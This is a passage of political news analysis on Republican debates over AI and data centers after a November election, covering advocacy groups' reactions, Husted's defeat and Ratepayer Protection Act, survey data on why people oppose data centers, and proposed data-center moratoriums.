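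Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted a broader break with the industry. He told Miller and Morris that the party should send the technology executives back to Silicon Valley and distance itself from Elon Musk, Jensen Huang and David Sacks. Amy Kremer of Humans First said that Republicans had bet on AI money and ignored their voters. Laura Loomer, who had defended Trump's chip policy in January, predicted that the technology companies would go back to supporting the left. Janet Kelly of the Alliance for a Better Future said voters expected very fast action on AI.

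Most of these people had wanted the party to restrain AI companies long before November, so it is not surprising that they read the results as support for that view. A writer at Hot Air, a conservative site with less invested in the question, thought gas prices, the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz and fatigue with Trump had mattered more than AI. He said anger about data centers may still have changed who voted, and he had seen more yard signs against data centers than for candidates in his part of Texas.

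Senate Republicans' own campaign committee had cautioned before the election that data centers were weighing Husted down like an "anchor". Husted responded with the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have made technology companies pay for the power and infrastructure their data centers use. Democrats blocked it, and Husted lost to Sherrod Brown, whose advertisements attacked him for giving data center developers tax breaks.

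### Power bills and catastrophic risk

In the August survey, opponents of data centers gave their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage was the most common reason, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life at 15 percent. Another 13 percent cited distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 percent cited utility bills. The published results don't separate Republicans' reasons from everyone else's.

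Politicians have nevertheless concentrated on electricity bills, though the evidence that data centers raise them is mixed. In May, the Congressional Research Service found little evidence that data centers had affected electricity rates nationwide, according to East Idaho News' *Data center battles started in the states. Now it's Congress under siege* (2026). Local effects can be larger. In Georgia, where the main utility wants to spend $15 billion on generating capacity mostly for data centers, customers had already seen six bill increases in two years. But analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Voters' Anger at High Electricity Bills and Data Centers* (2025) also blame grid repairs and protection against storms and wildfires for rising bills around the country.

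Steinhauser thinks data centers represent broader worries, including the fear that AI will take people's jobs. CBS News' exit poll offers some support for this, since voters who expected AI to do more harm than good also opposed data centers in their communities. But those voters could have been thinking of unemployment, children's chatbots or fake videos, so this result doesn't show how many Republicans worry that a model could help make a pathogen or escape human control.

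A moratorium on data centers could still affect catastrophic risk, because developers need computing power to train larger models. The effect might be small if they moved construction to other states or countries. Hawley's version would end once Congress protected electricity customers, even if no one had tested any models. The moratorium that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in March has broader conditions, covering workers, consumers and the environment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026).

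Husted's bill is an easier choice than either moratorium for Republicans who want to respond to the anger over data centers. Trump said he would have signed it, and its supporters never had to take a position on frontier models.
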